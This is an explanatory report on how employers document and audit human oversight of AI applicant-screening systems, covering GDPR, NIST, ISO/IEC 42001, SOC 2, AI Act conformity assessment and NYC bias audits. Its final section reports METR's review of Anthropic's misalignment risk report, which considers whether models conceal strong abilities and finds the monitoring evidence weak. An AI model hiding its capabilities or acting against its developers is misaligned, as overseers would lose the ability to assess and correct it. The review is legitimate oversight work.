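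If a recruiter made a real decision, the GDPR's Article 15(1)(h) may not apply, but the AI Act's right to an explanation can, since it covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The employer should prepare to explain rejections in either case.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus. As of early December 2026, the proposal has not become law. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

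The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions can begin once Parliament has a position too, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). On 19 November, a coalition of civil society groups, trade unions and others published an appeal against the plans (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

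The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the Commission's version would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. The member states seem to have listened, since an April note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition but relaxes the contract exception. The preamble of the May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), explains that a company could use a solely automated decision even if a person could have made it. That would help an employer with 40 applications a day, whose claim that automation is necessary is currently weak. Applicants could still demand human intervention afterwards.

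The same draft would let companies treat an access request as excessive if they can show that the person had an abusive intention. This matters for evidence because people use access requests to prepare disputes. Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) notes that Uber drivers have done so to defend their employment rights. It reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. If the amendments apply by March 2028, the employer in the running case will have to check its procedures against the final text.

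### Why accountability does not justify keeping everything

Under the GDPR's data minimisation principle, the employer must be able to connect each field in a log with a specific purpose, and "it might be useful in an audit" is too vague to count as one. To answer every question about the applicant, the employer would need to log her CV, her score, everything the recruiter did on screen and perhaps her sex and ethnic origin, but the principle rules out most of that.

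The duty to demonstrate compliance also doesn't justify unlimited storage. Under Article 11, a controller that no longer needs to identify people for its own purposes doesn't have to keep identifying data solely to comply with the GDPR.

Applicants can ask an employer to erase their data under Article 17. The employer can refuse if it needs the data for legal claims or if a law requires it to keep the data, as the AI Act does for logs for at least six months. Once neither reason applies, the employer has to delete the data even if nobody asks. Data is harder to erase from a log that allows only additions, so the employer should keep names and CV text out of such a log.

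Pseudonymisation reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. The employer replaces a name with a code and stores the key separately. The log remains personal data for the employer, which has the key. Whether it is also personal data for an outside auditor without the key depends on whether the auditor could realistically identify anyone. An entry about the only applicant for a specialised job might identify her. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data, but the Council wants to keep the current one.

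### Which fields to keep in the running case

The employer could divide the data as follows.

| Data | What to do in the log | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's name, address, email and photo | Drop | The applicant database already holds them |
| Application number | Use as a pseudonym | It links the entry to the applicant through a key with restricted access |
| Full CV | Drop, but record which version the system scored | A second copy would make erasure harder |
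| Facts the system used, such as years of experience | Keep | The employer needs them to explain the score |
| Score, recommendation, cut-off, and versions of the system and job description | Keep | They show what the system actually did |
| Times when the recruiter opened the CV and decided | Keep | They are evidence of human involvement |
| Recruiter's decision and reason | Keep, with a short text field | The reason supports an explanation, but long notes attract irrelevant remarks |
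| Recruiter's name | Replace with a staff code | An auditor can check training and authority through the key |
| Keystrokes, mouse movements and screen recordings | Drop | They intrude on the recruiter and add little |
| Applicant's sex or ethnic origin | Drop | Any lawful testing for discrimination needs a separate dataset with tighter access |

In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the CJEU held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. The same logic applies to a recruiter's comments in the reason field, so the applicant can normally obtain them. Recruiters should know this before they write, and should not mention matters such as health or family plans.

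Leaving the full CV out of the log works only if the applicant database keeps the CV for as long as the log is kept. If the database deletes the CV after three months, the log will still show that a recruiter spent forty seconds on a document, but nobody will be able to judge whether the decision was reasonable.

### Justifying more than six months

For the first six months, the employer can rely on its legal obligation under the AI Act to keep at least the logs that the high-risk system generates automatically. The employer may need another legal basis from the first day to keep a record of a decision that the recruiter entered in a separate applicant database, most plausibly its legitimate interest in defending itself against claims.

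That interest can also justify a longer period, if the employer ties it to an actual deadline. Time limits for discrimination claims differ greatly between EU countries. In France, an applicant has five years from when the discrimination comes to light. If the employer is in a country where the limit is twelve months from the rejection, it could reasonably keep the records for fifteen months, which allows three months for a claim filed on the last day to reach it. It would then keep the applicant's entry from mid-March 2028 until mid-June 2029.

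Full access for the whole period would be harder to defend. After six months, the employer could restrict the pseudonymised log and its key to the few people who handle complaints. After fifteen months, it could delete the entries and keep only monthly totals of recommendations and overrides, if the groups are large enough that no one can identify an individual.

If the applicant files a claim, the employer should suspend deletion for everyone who applied for the same job, because a discrimination claim usually depends on how the employer treated the other applicants. It has no reason to suspend deletion for other jobs. The employer should justify the fifteen-month period in its impact assessment and state it in its Article 30 record. An employer that keeps everything for five years because storage is cheap would struggle to justify that period to an authority.

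### Recruiters' own privacy

The log also shows how fast each recruiter works, when she takes breaks and how often she disagrees with the system, so it soon becomes a detailed record of her performance. She has the same GDPR rights as the applicant, including access to her own data.

The employer must tell recruiters what it records and why. Recruiters' consent is a weak legal basis for logging, since few employees feel free to refuse. The GDPR also allows countries to adopt special rules for employment, and some give staff representatives a say. In Germany, for example, works councils have co-determination rights over technical equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The employer should therefore involve the works council before it starts logging.

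The employer also has to decide whether managers may use review times in appraisals. If the only stated purpose is to prove oversight, using the data to discipline recruiters over their review times would probably breach purpose limitation. It would also make the evidence less reliable, because recruiters who expect a penalty for quick decisions can leave a CV open while they do something else, and the log would count that time as review.

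An auditor has to be able to check that the person who made a decision had the necessary training and authority, so logs can't be completely anonymous. They can identify staff by code instead. A compliance officer can hold the key linking codes to names and use it for complaints or audit samples, while line managers see only team totals.

The applicant may want to know who rejected her. In *Pankki S* (2023), the CJEU held that a customer of a Finnish bank was entitled to know when and why its staff had looked up his data. He was not entitled to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions unless he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and even then the employees' rights had to be taken into account. The applicant can therefore probably learn that someone reviewed her file at 14:07, but not who. If she has grounds to argue that the recruiter was biased or had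 no authority to decide, she has a stronger claim to the name, and an authority or court may have to weigh that claim against the recruiter's privacy.

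## What the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 ask organisations to show

The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both address who answers for the overseers' work, which the AI Act leaves open for employers. An organisation that follows either one must decide who is responsible for AI risks, record the decision and periodically check whether the arrangement still works. Both are voluntary and give the rejected logistics planner no rights, but the records an employer produces under them may be the best it has when she asks what happened.

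### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture across the organisation. Map means establishing what a particular system is for, who uses it and whom it could harm. Measure means testing for those risks and tracking them, and Manage means deciding which risks to address and addressing them. In the running case, the employer maps when it notes that the system might misread foreign job titles, measures when it counts how often this happens, and manages the risk when it tells recruiters to ignore the score on such applications.

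The NIST framework divides its functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as documented roles, but the framework doesn't require any specific evidence that an organisation has achieved it. It sets no standard form, list of log fields or retention period. NIST writes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations can choose the outcomes that suit their resources. A companion Playbook, also voluntary, suggests actions and documentation for each outcome.

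Eight of the outcomes directly concern oversight and records. The last column of the table gives examples of what the employer could show for each.

| Outcome | What the framework describes | What the employer could show |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.5 | A plan to monitor and periodically review risk management, with clear roles and a set frequency | A calendar of quarterly reviews chaired by the HR director, with minutes |
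| GOVERN 2.1 | Documented roles and lines of communication for AI risks, clear to staff throughout the organisation | A responsibility chart, and the route by which a recruiter reports odd scores |
| GOVERN 3.2 | Policies that define and differentiate people's roles in using and overseeing AI systems | A policy under which the system recommends, a recruiter decides and a second recruiter reviews recommended rejections |
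| MAP 3.5 | Defined, assessed and documented processes for human oversight | The step-by-step review procedure and the results of a trial of it |
| MEASURE 2.4 | Monitoring of the system's functionality and behaviour in production | Monthly figures on scores, recommendations and overrides for each model version |
| MEASURE 2.8 | A documented examination of transparency and accountability risks | A risk register entry noting that recruiters cannot see why an applicant scored 41, and what the employer did about it |
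| MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms and responsibilities for overriding or switching off a system that departs from its intended use | A shutdown procedure, and the record of a drill or a real stoppage |
| MANAGE 4.1 | A working plan for monitoring after deployment, including user feedback, appeals, overrides, incidents, changes and decommissioning | The plan, a register of applicants' appeals, incident reports and change records |

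Some of these outcomes are much easier to show than others. A policy is enough for GOVERN 3.2, and the employer could write one in an afternoon without changing how any recruiter works. For MAP 3.5, the organisation must also have assessed its oversight process, and how hard that is depends largely on what the employer counts as an assessment. A compliance officer could read the review procedure and judge it sensible, or ten recruiters could try it on old applications and find that they can't finish in the time the staffing plan allows. Both would fit the wording, but only the trial would reveal why a recruiter might spend just forty seconds on a review.

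MANAGE 2.4 is hard to satisfy with written procedures alone, because the organisation has to apply the mechanisms and the people responsible have to understand their role. Suppose an update in April 2028 lowers the scores of applicants with foreign job titles. The employer would need a record of who noticed, who decided to stop using the scores, when recruiters stopped and what happened to the applications already in the queue. If the provider hosts the software, the employer can tell recruiters to disregard the scores but can't restore the old version of the model. Its procedure therefore needs to name a contact at the provider who can, and a drill should include calling that person.

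MANAGE 4.1 goes further than EU law on appeals. Its monitoring plan includes an appeal mechanism whether or not a person took part in the decision, whereas the GDPR's right to contest a decision covers only those made solely by automated means. An employer that followed MANAGE 4.1 would have a procedure for the logistics planner's appeal and could count how many appeals succeed.

None of the 72 outcomes mentions event logs, but in practice the employer needs them to report last month's overrides. If it calculated the monthly totals and then deleted the log entries, it would still have good evidence for MEASURE 2.4 but no evidence about any individual applicant.

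### The draft successor

NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, on 9 December and is seeking public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", which makes the new framework sound as if it covers only systems far more capable than today's hiring software.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity for NIST. The agency's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, now calls this work the "Cyber SI Profile". On its *Cyber SI Profile* page, the centre writes that some organisations "may not yet be using SI", which would be odd if SI meant superhuman machines. SI therefore seems to be a new label for AI in general, and a recruitment-screening system would probably still be in scope.

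The diagram published with the announcement has the same four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It doesn't show what will happen to individual outcomes. None of the eight outcomes in the table mentions the subjects that the White House told NIST to remove, but GOVERN 3.2, on human oversight, belongs to a category whose heading is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. If NIST deletes or rewrites that category, it might have to move or renumber GOVERN 3.2 even if it keeps the outcome.

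Until NIST adopts a final text, version 1.0 is the edition to use. An employer that files its evidence by outcome number should also record the edition, because a reviewer in 2028 might look up GOVERN 3.2 in the new version and find something else.

### How an ISO/IEC 42001 management system works

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a management system in which the employer repeatedly assesses the risks of AI screening, chooses controls, operates them, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. The standard shares its clause structure with ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows those can extend its audits to AI.

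The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is India's identical edition of ISO/IEC 42001, and the European standards body CEN adopted the text without changes in March 2026. CEN's adoption does not in itself make the text a harmonised standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, organisations that follow it are presumed to comply with the relevant EU law. A separate European standard, EN 18286, covers the AI Act's duty on quality management.

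The organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers and must document that scope. An employer could limit the scope to its customer-service chatbot and hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that does not cover hiring, so anyone relying on a certificate should read the scope first.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, top management must make someone responsible for ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard, and for reporting to top management on how it performs. The reporting duty could matter in the running case, because directors who receive a report giving the average review time as forty seconds can hardly claim later that they didn't know.

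### Documents and checks

Clause 7.5 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers "documented information", which includes procedures and records of results. The organisation must keep what the standard requires, plus anything else the organisation considers necessary for the management system to be effective. Each item needs suitable identification, such as a title, date and author, and someone must review and approve it. The organisation must also control access, storage, changes and retention, and protect the information against improper use and loss of integrity.

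In November 2028, the employer should therefore be able to produce the review procedure that applied in March, even if it has rewritten the procedure twice since then. But clause 7.5 sets no minimum retention period, so an auditor may question an employer's rule of discarding old versions after three months but cannot cite a required period that the rule violates.

Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, how and when, and to keep evidence of the results. It allows the employer either to count completed second reviews or to measure how many mistakes those reviews catch. But it also requires the organisation to evaluate whether the management system is effective, so an auditor could reasonably ask how a count of completed reviews helps with that.

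Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals. The auditors must be objective and impartial, which rules out the head of recruitment auditing her own team. Suppose an internal auditor checks 25 recommended rejections and finds that four applicants were sent their letters without a second review. Under clause 10.2, the employer must deal with the failure, consider what caused it and keep a record of what it did. If the reviews were missed because nobody covered for a recruiter on holiday, the employer might set up a cover rota, and the next audit could check whether it helped.

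Clause 9.3 requires top management to review the whole system at planned intervals. The review must consider monitoring results, audit findings and the trend in failures, and the organisation must keep evidence of the outcome. The minutes of these reviews would be among the most useful documents for an authority to request if it wants to know whether senior managers were aware of a problem with oversight.

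### Controls on roles, operation and logs

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, and Annex B gives guidance on each. Control A.3.2 requires the organisation to define and allocate roles and responsibilities for AI according to its needs. The employer could show this with the responsibility chart it would use for NIST's GOVERN 2.1.

A.6.2.6 requires the organisation to define and document what the AI system needs for ongoing operation, including at least system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. In the running case, a short operating manual could state who reads the monthly figures, who tests an update before recruiters see its scores, and whom recruiters call when the system is down.

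A.6.2.8 requires the organisation to determine at which phases of the AI system's life cycle it keeps event logs, which must include at least the time when the system is in use. The control does not specify what an entry contains, but the guidance in Annex B suggests the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside the range of intended operation. A score of 41 is a normal output, so an employer that logged only these items might have no record of it. The examples also omit the recruiter's decision. For retention, the guidance refers to the system's intended use, the organisation's own policies and any legal requirements, so the six-month minimum comes from the AI Act.

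Companies that sell compliance services sometimes make the guidance sound stricter than it is. Aviso Consultancy's *AI system recording of event logs* says that an organisation "shall" ensure automatic logging for the AI systems it deploys. ISO standards use "shall" for requirements, but this passage comes from the guidance, where the standard uses "should". An organisation doesn't have to justify departing from the guidance.

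None of the 38 controls in Annex A is specifically about human oversight. Annex B mentions oversight as an area that may need defined roles, and it recommends human reviewers with authority to override the system as one way to pursue responsible use. An employer whose risk assessment overlooked automation bias could therefore work through all of Annex A without adopting a control against it, unless an auditor challenged the assessment.

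### Leaving out a control

An organisation doesn't have to adopt every control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. Under clause 6.1.3, it decides how to treat the risks it has found and which controls it needs. It then compares its list with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any necessary controls, and adds its own where Annex A falls short. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. An organisation can exclude a control because, for example, its risk assessment found the control unnecessary, or no law or other external requirement calls for it.

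The employer's statement might contain these four entries:

| Control | Decision | Justification given | Is it convincing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.7.2, data for developing AI systems | Exclude | The employer buys its AI systems and does not train them | Yes, until it starts tuning a model on its own hiring data |
| A.6.2.8, event logs | Exclude | The provider keeps the logs | No, because the AI Act requires the employer to keep any logs it controls |
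| A.3.2, roles and responsibilities | Include | Recruiters, HR managers and IT staff all handle the system | Yes |
| Second review of recommended rejections (the employer's own control) | Include | The risk assessment found that recruiters may follow the score too readily | Yes, and an auditor can now test it |

The employer could correct the second entry by including A.6.2.8 and describing how it and the provider divide the logging. The provider would log the scores under a contract that gives the employer copies, and the employer would log its recruiters' decisions. Control A.10.2 already requires the organisation to make sure that responsibilities are allocated between itself and its suppliers, so the contract would count as evidence for both controls.

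The fourth entry is a demanding control that the employer added itself, so auditors can fault the employer for lapses such as the four missing reviews in June. A competitor without this control would have a cleaner audit but probably worse oversight. Customers comparing two certified companies should therefore ask for their statements of applicability as well as their certificates.

### Outcomes without an assessor, and an assessor of processes

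NIST does not certify organisations against its framework. If a provider describes its screening system as "aligned with the NIST AI RMF", that is the provider's own judgement, and another company could use the same phrase after adopting only a few of the framework's outcomes. A customer can ask to see the records behind the claim, but the framework sets no minimum standard to compare them with. In 2023 NIST deferred evaluating whether using the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

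Under ISO/IEC 42001, an independent certification body can examine the employer's records. Its auditor checks that the employer assesses risks, operates its controls and corrects failures, but does not rescore applications or count the good candidates the system rejected. An employer whose system wrongly rejects 800 applicants a year could in principle keep its certificate, provided it had assessed that risk, applied the controls it chose and obtained management's approval for the remaining risk.

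It therefore makes sense to use the two together. The NIST outcomes can serve as a list of questions about the screening system and the people around it, while ISO/IEC 42001 supplies document control, audits and someone from outside to check them. NIST's published crosswalk, which matches the framework's outcomes to clauses and guidance in the final draft of the ISO standard, is a reasonable place to start.

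However, an organisation can meet one provision without satisfying the one the crosswalk matches it to. GOVERN 1.6, for example, calls for an inventory of AI systems. The crosswalk matches it to guidance on documenting data, tools, computing resources and staff, but an employer could document all of these for its screening system and overlook a second AI tool that one department bought on its own. GOVERN 1.7 calls for procedures to retire AI systems safely. The crosswalk matches it to guidance on operation and monitoring, but the minimum in control A.6.2.6 does not include retirement. An employer that relied on the crosswalk could pass its audit and still have no plan for retrieving its logs when it stops using the system.

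## How SOC 2 reports, certification and conformity assessment test the evidence

An employer choosing an applicant-screening system may receive a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a declaration that the system conforms to the EU AI Act. Outside auditors issue the report and the certificate, but the provider writes the declaration after assessing its own system. None of the three requires anyone to measure how many good applicants the employer's recruiters reject.

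### What a SOC 2 auditor examines

In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accounting firm compares a company's controls with the Trust Services Criteria, which the AICPA issued in 2017. Of the 61 criteria, 33 cover security and are part of almost every examination. The company chooses whether to add those on the other four subjects, such as processing integrity. Most criteria describe a result, such as testing and approving software changes, and the company designs its own controls to achieve it.

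Four groups of criteria matter most for a screening system.

| Criteria | What the auditor could test at the provider | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Access (CC6) | Whether only authorised engineers can change the scoring model, and whether people who leave lose their accounts | Whether recruiters at the employer have the authority to overrule a score |
| Monitoring of operations (CC7) | Whether staff investigate alerts about failures and unusual activity | Whether scores have become less accurate, unless the provider set up an alert for that |
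| Change management (CC8) | Whether somebody tested and approved each update before its release | Whether the tests included applicants with foreign job titles |
| Processing integrity (PI1) | Whether every application received a score, based on the right job description | Whether 41 was a fair score for the logistics planner |

Processing integrity means that processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. The auditor judges this against the company's own objectives, so the criteria do not necessarily test whether a score is fair. A provider that promised customers 85% agreement with expert recruiters would need controls to support that promise. If it promised only to score each application within a minute, a system that met the time limit could satisfy the criteria even if its scores were poor.

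None of the 61 SOC 2 criteria concerns human oversight of AI. A provider can still design an oversight control, such as blocking rejection emails until a recruiter has opened the CV, and have the auditor test it under processing integrity. The AICPA also lets a SOC 2 report cover additional criteria from other sources. When it revised the explanatory notes to its own criteria in 2022, it added no criteria for AI. A customer should ask the auditor whether the AICPA has added any since, and check the auditor's opinion, which names the criteria used.

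### Periods and exceptions

A type 2 report covers the design of controls and how they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A report on the six months from 1 February 2028 would include the day in mid-March when the system scored the logistics planner. If the period had ended on 29 February, the provider might offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important had changed since, but no auditor tests that statement.

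The most useful part of a type 2 report is the list of controls, tests and results. Suppose the provider requires a second engineer to approve every change to the scoring model. The auditor selects 25 changes and finds that one, an urgent fix on 10 March, had no approval. The report will list this as an exception. The auditor then decides whether the provider met the criterion anyway, perhaps because automated tests also checked the fix. If so, the auditor can still give an unqualified opinion, meaning one without reservations.

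An employer that reads only the opinion would miss the exception. The exception would matter to the logistics planner because an unapproved change a few days before her application could have affected her score.

### The controls left to the customer

A SOC 2 report usually lists controls that the provider assumes its customers operate, known as complementary user entity controls. For a system that screens job applicants, these might include removing the accounts of recruiters who leave, keeping job descriptions up to date and reviewing the system's recommendations before rejecting anyone. The provider's auditor does not test these controls.

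The only mention of human oversight in the report may therefore be an assumption that the employer provides it. An employer that files the report without reading this list could believe it has evidence of oversight when it is actually expected to do the oversight itself. The employer should assign each item on the list to a named person and keep its own records of the work.

Suppliers create a similar gap. If the provider rents its servers, its report can exclude the cloud supplier's controls and state what the provider assumes the supplier does. The employer would then need the cloud supplier's own SOC 2 report to learn how that supplier protects the stored logs.

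The employer does not sell such a service, so it is unlikely to have a SOC 2 report on its own recruiters. A recruitment agency that screens applicants for client companies could commission a report that includes its second reviews among the controls.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

Certification bodies for management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. For AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds requirements, including what auditors must know about AI. National accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. Companies can sell certificates without accreditation, so a customer should check that the issuer is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 specifically.

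The first audit has two stages. At stage one, the auditors read the employer's documents and judge whether the employer is ready for a full audit. They would notice then if the statement of applicability, which lists and justifies the employer's chosen controls, were missing. At stage two, they interview staff and examine records to see whether the employer operates the system it described. To check the second review of recommended rejections, they might ask a recruiter to demonstrate it and then look up a few past cases.

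A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the management system, so they may not look at recruiters' reviews every year. They carry out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate.

Auditors classify failures as major or minor. Four missing reviews might count as minor if the employer had found them itself and dealt with the cause, but as major if nobody had noticed for a year. The employer must correct a major failure before it can get the certificate, but for a minor one it only needs a plan to correct it.

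Outsiders usually see only the certificate, which gives the scope and dates but no test results. By contrast, a customer who receives a SOC 2 Type 2 report can read what the auditor tested and what went wrong.

### The AI Act's two routes

Before launching a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment under one of the Act's two procedures. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks its own quality management system, its technical documentation, and whether its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by an EU country, does the assessment. It can examine training data, demand further tests or run tests itself, and it audits the quality system periodically after issuing a certificate.

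Article 43 prescribes internal control for recruitment systems, with no notified body, although Verma and colleagues list employment among the fields in which notified bodies evaluate AI systems. The notified-body route is mainly for biometric systems, whose providers can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Systems in products such as medical devices follow the assessment rules for those products. The Commission can extend the notified-body route to hiring later.

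The provider therefore assesses its own screening system, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. Nobody outside the provider has to examine the software first, although an authority can inspect the file afterwards. An employer who knows the marking from toys and electrical goods may assume that a laboratory tested the software.

Even a notified body would learn little about the employer's recruiters, because the assessment takes place before they start using the system. The assessment can establish that an override button exists and that the instructions explain it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into specific checks. These are either controls, which check processes and safeguards, or tests, which measure how a system behaves. Five of the seven checks for technical robustness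 are tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks, but all seven checks for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that a person can take over at any time and that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions.

The list is not meant to be exhaustive, and an assessor could add a test of oversight. For example, the provider could give twenty recruiters a set of old applications with some deliberately wrong recommendations and count the errors they catch. A poor result would suggest a problem with the design before any real applicant was affected.

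### What a sample of 25 can miss

Auditors commonly test 25 to 60 instances of a control that operates many times a day. Suppose the employer's recruiters skipped the second review for 5% of the 8,000 recommended rejections, or 400 applicants. An auditor who tested 25 randomly chosen cases would have about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of finding no skipped reviews.

The auditor needs 59 cases to bring this risk below 5%, since 0.95^58 is 5.1% and 0.95^59 is 4.8%. Rarer failures need much larger samples.

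| Share of reviews skipped | Applicants affected | Chance that 25 cases reveal nothing | Chance that 59 cases reveal nothing | Cases needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 78% | 55% | 299 |
| 5% | 400 | 28% | 4.8% | 59 |
| 10% | 800 | 7% | 0.2% | 29 |

The formula assumes a very long list of cases. With 8,000 cases, the auditor would need slightly fewer than 299 to detect the 1% failure rate, and the other figures barely change.

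By the same arithmetic, an auditor who finds no skipped reviews in a sample of 25 can be 95% confident only that recruiters skipped fewer than about 11% of all reviews, which could still leave about 900 applicants without one. The internal auditor who found four missing reviews in a sample of 25 knows that the control failed, but the true share of missing reviews could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%.

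How the auditor draws the sample matters as much as its size. If she samples from the file of completed reviews, she will find a review every time, even if recruiters skipped many. She has to start from the list of recommended rejections and check whether each one has a review. She also has to choose the cases at random, because an HR manager who picks the 25 cases will probably pick well-documented ones.

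### Testing every case

If the logs are complete, the auditor does not need to sample at all to find skipped reviews. She can match every recommended rejection with its second review by application number, and have a computer list four kinds of failure:

- no second review exists
- the review took place after the rejection letter went out
- the same recruiter carried out both reviews
- the second reviewer had not completed the required training on that date.

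A short program would find all 400 skipped reviews in seconds, and the employer could reopen those applications. With a sample, the employer would know that a problem existed but not which applicants were affected.

The auditor first has to establish that the logs are complete. If the employer received 10,000 applications but the log contains 9,700 scores, somebody has to explain the other 300. Each rejection letter in the email system should match a decision in the log. She also needs assurance that nobody altered the entries, which depends on how the company built the log.

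A 40-second confirmation would still pass all four tests. But because the program does the matching, the auditor can spend her time judging the quality of the reviews, for instance through a blind reassessment of 59 rejected applications.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required checks of hiring software for longer than the EU has. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

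An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it recommends inviting 24% of men and 18% of women, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and continue to use the tool.

Unlike most of the checks described above, the audit measures outcomes, but only this one kind. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tried an AI interview app and scored 6 out of 9 for English competency after answering only in German. A tool that makes this mistake equally often for every group could have excellent ratios. The audit also does not examine whether recruiters ever disagree with the tool.

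Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools and some may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The city's rules apply to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer could therefore say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several and publish nothing, and outsiders could not tell whether it had broken the law.

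Under the EU AI Act, a screening system remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision, whereas an employer in New York can cite the recruiter's role as a reason to avoid the audit. Nobody routinely asks the employer for the override figures that would support or undermine that claim.

Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), state auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while DCWP had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised DCWP's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,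 NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP has committed to adopting most of the audit's recommendations.

The gap between 17 and one arose when two teams looked at the same companies under the same law. A low number of recorded breaches may therefore depend more on how thoroughly inspectors check than on how well companies comply. This is worrying for the EU, where authorities are the main outside check on providers that assess themselves.

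### An accusation of ready-made SOC 2 reports

Delve is a US start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and similar documents. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused it of faking compliance for hundreds of customers (Deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The evidence included what the writer described as leaked SOC 2 reports. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Deepdelver found that every report used the same wording to describe how effective a certain security procedure was.

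Delve rejected much of this on 20 March. It said that most compliance platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards, so reports should be expected to overlap. It also said that its templates were "starting points only" and that customers were responsible for reviewing and finalising their own material.

The reply is reasonable for the descriptions of controls, since two small software companies may well use the same cloud service and the same rule for removing old accounts. Identical test results are more suspicious, because the auditor is supposed to have examined different records at each company. But auditors routinely use stock phrases such as "no exceptions noted", so matching text alone doesn't prove that nobody carried out the tests.

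Around 3 April, the start-up investor Y Combinator asked Delve to leave its programme, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026). By then Delve also faced accusations that it had sold another company's open-source software as its own, so Y Combinator's decision does not establish that the reports were false.

A customer can protect itself to some extent by looking for details that would be hard to copy from one report to another, such as how many model updates the provider released in the period, how many of them the auditor tested, and whether the system description names the screening product. The customer can also contact the accounting firm to confirm that it issued the report, and ask whether the firm has passed a recent peer review, in which other accountants inspect its work.

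### METR's review of a developer's own evidence

An outside reviewer can also examine a developer's reasoning instead of testing a list of controls. METR, an AI-testing organisation, has done this for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by acting against their developers' intentions. One of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.

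Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

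A pass-or-fail assessment would have hidden most of this. If asked only whether the risk was low, the reviewers would have said yes, and readers would not have learned that the evidence was too weak to rule out misalignment. Likewise, an employer with good shortlists might not discover that its oversight was useless until the scoring system got worse.

The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not inspect the monitoring it describes. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

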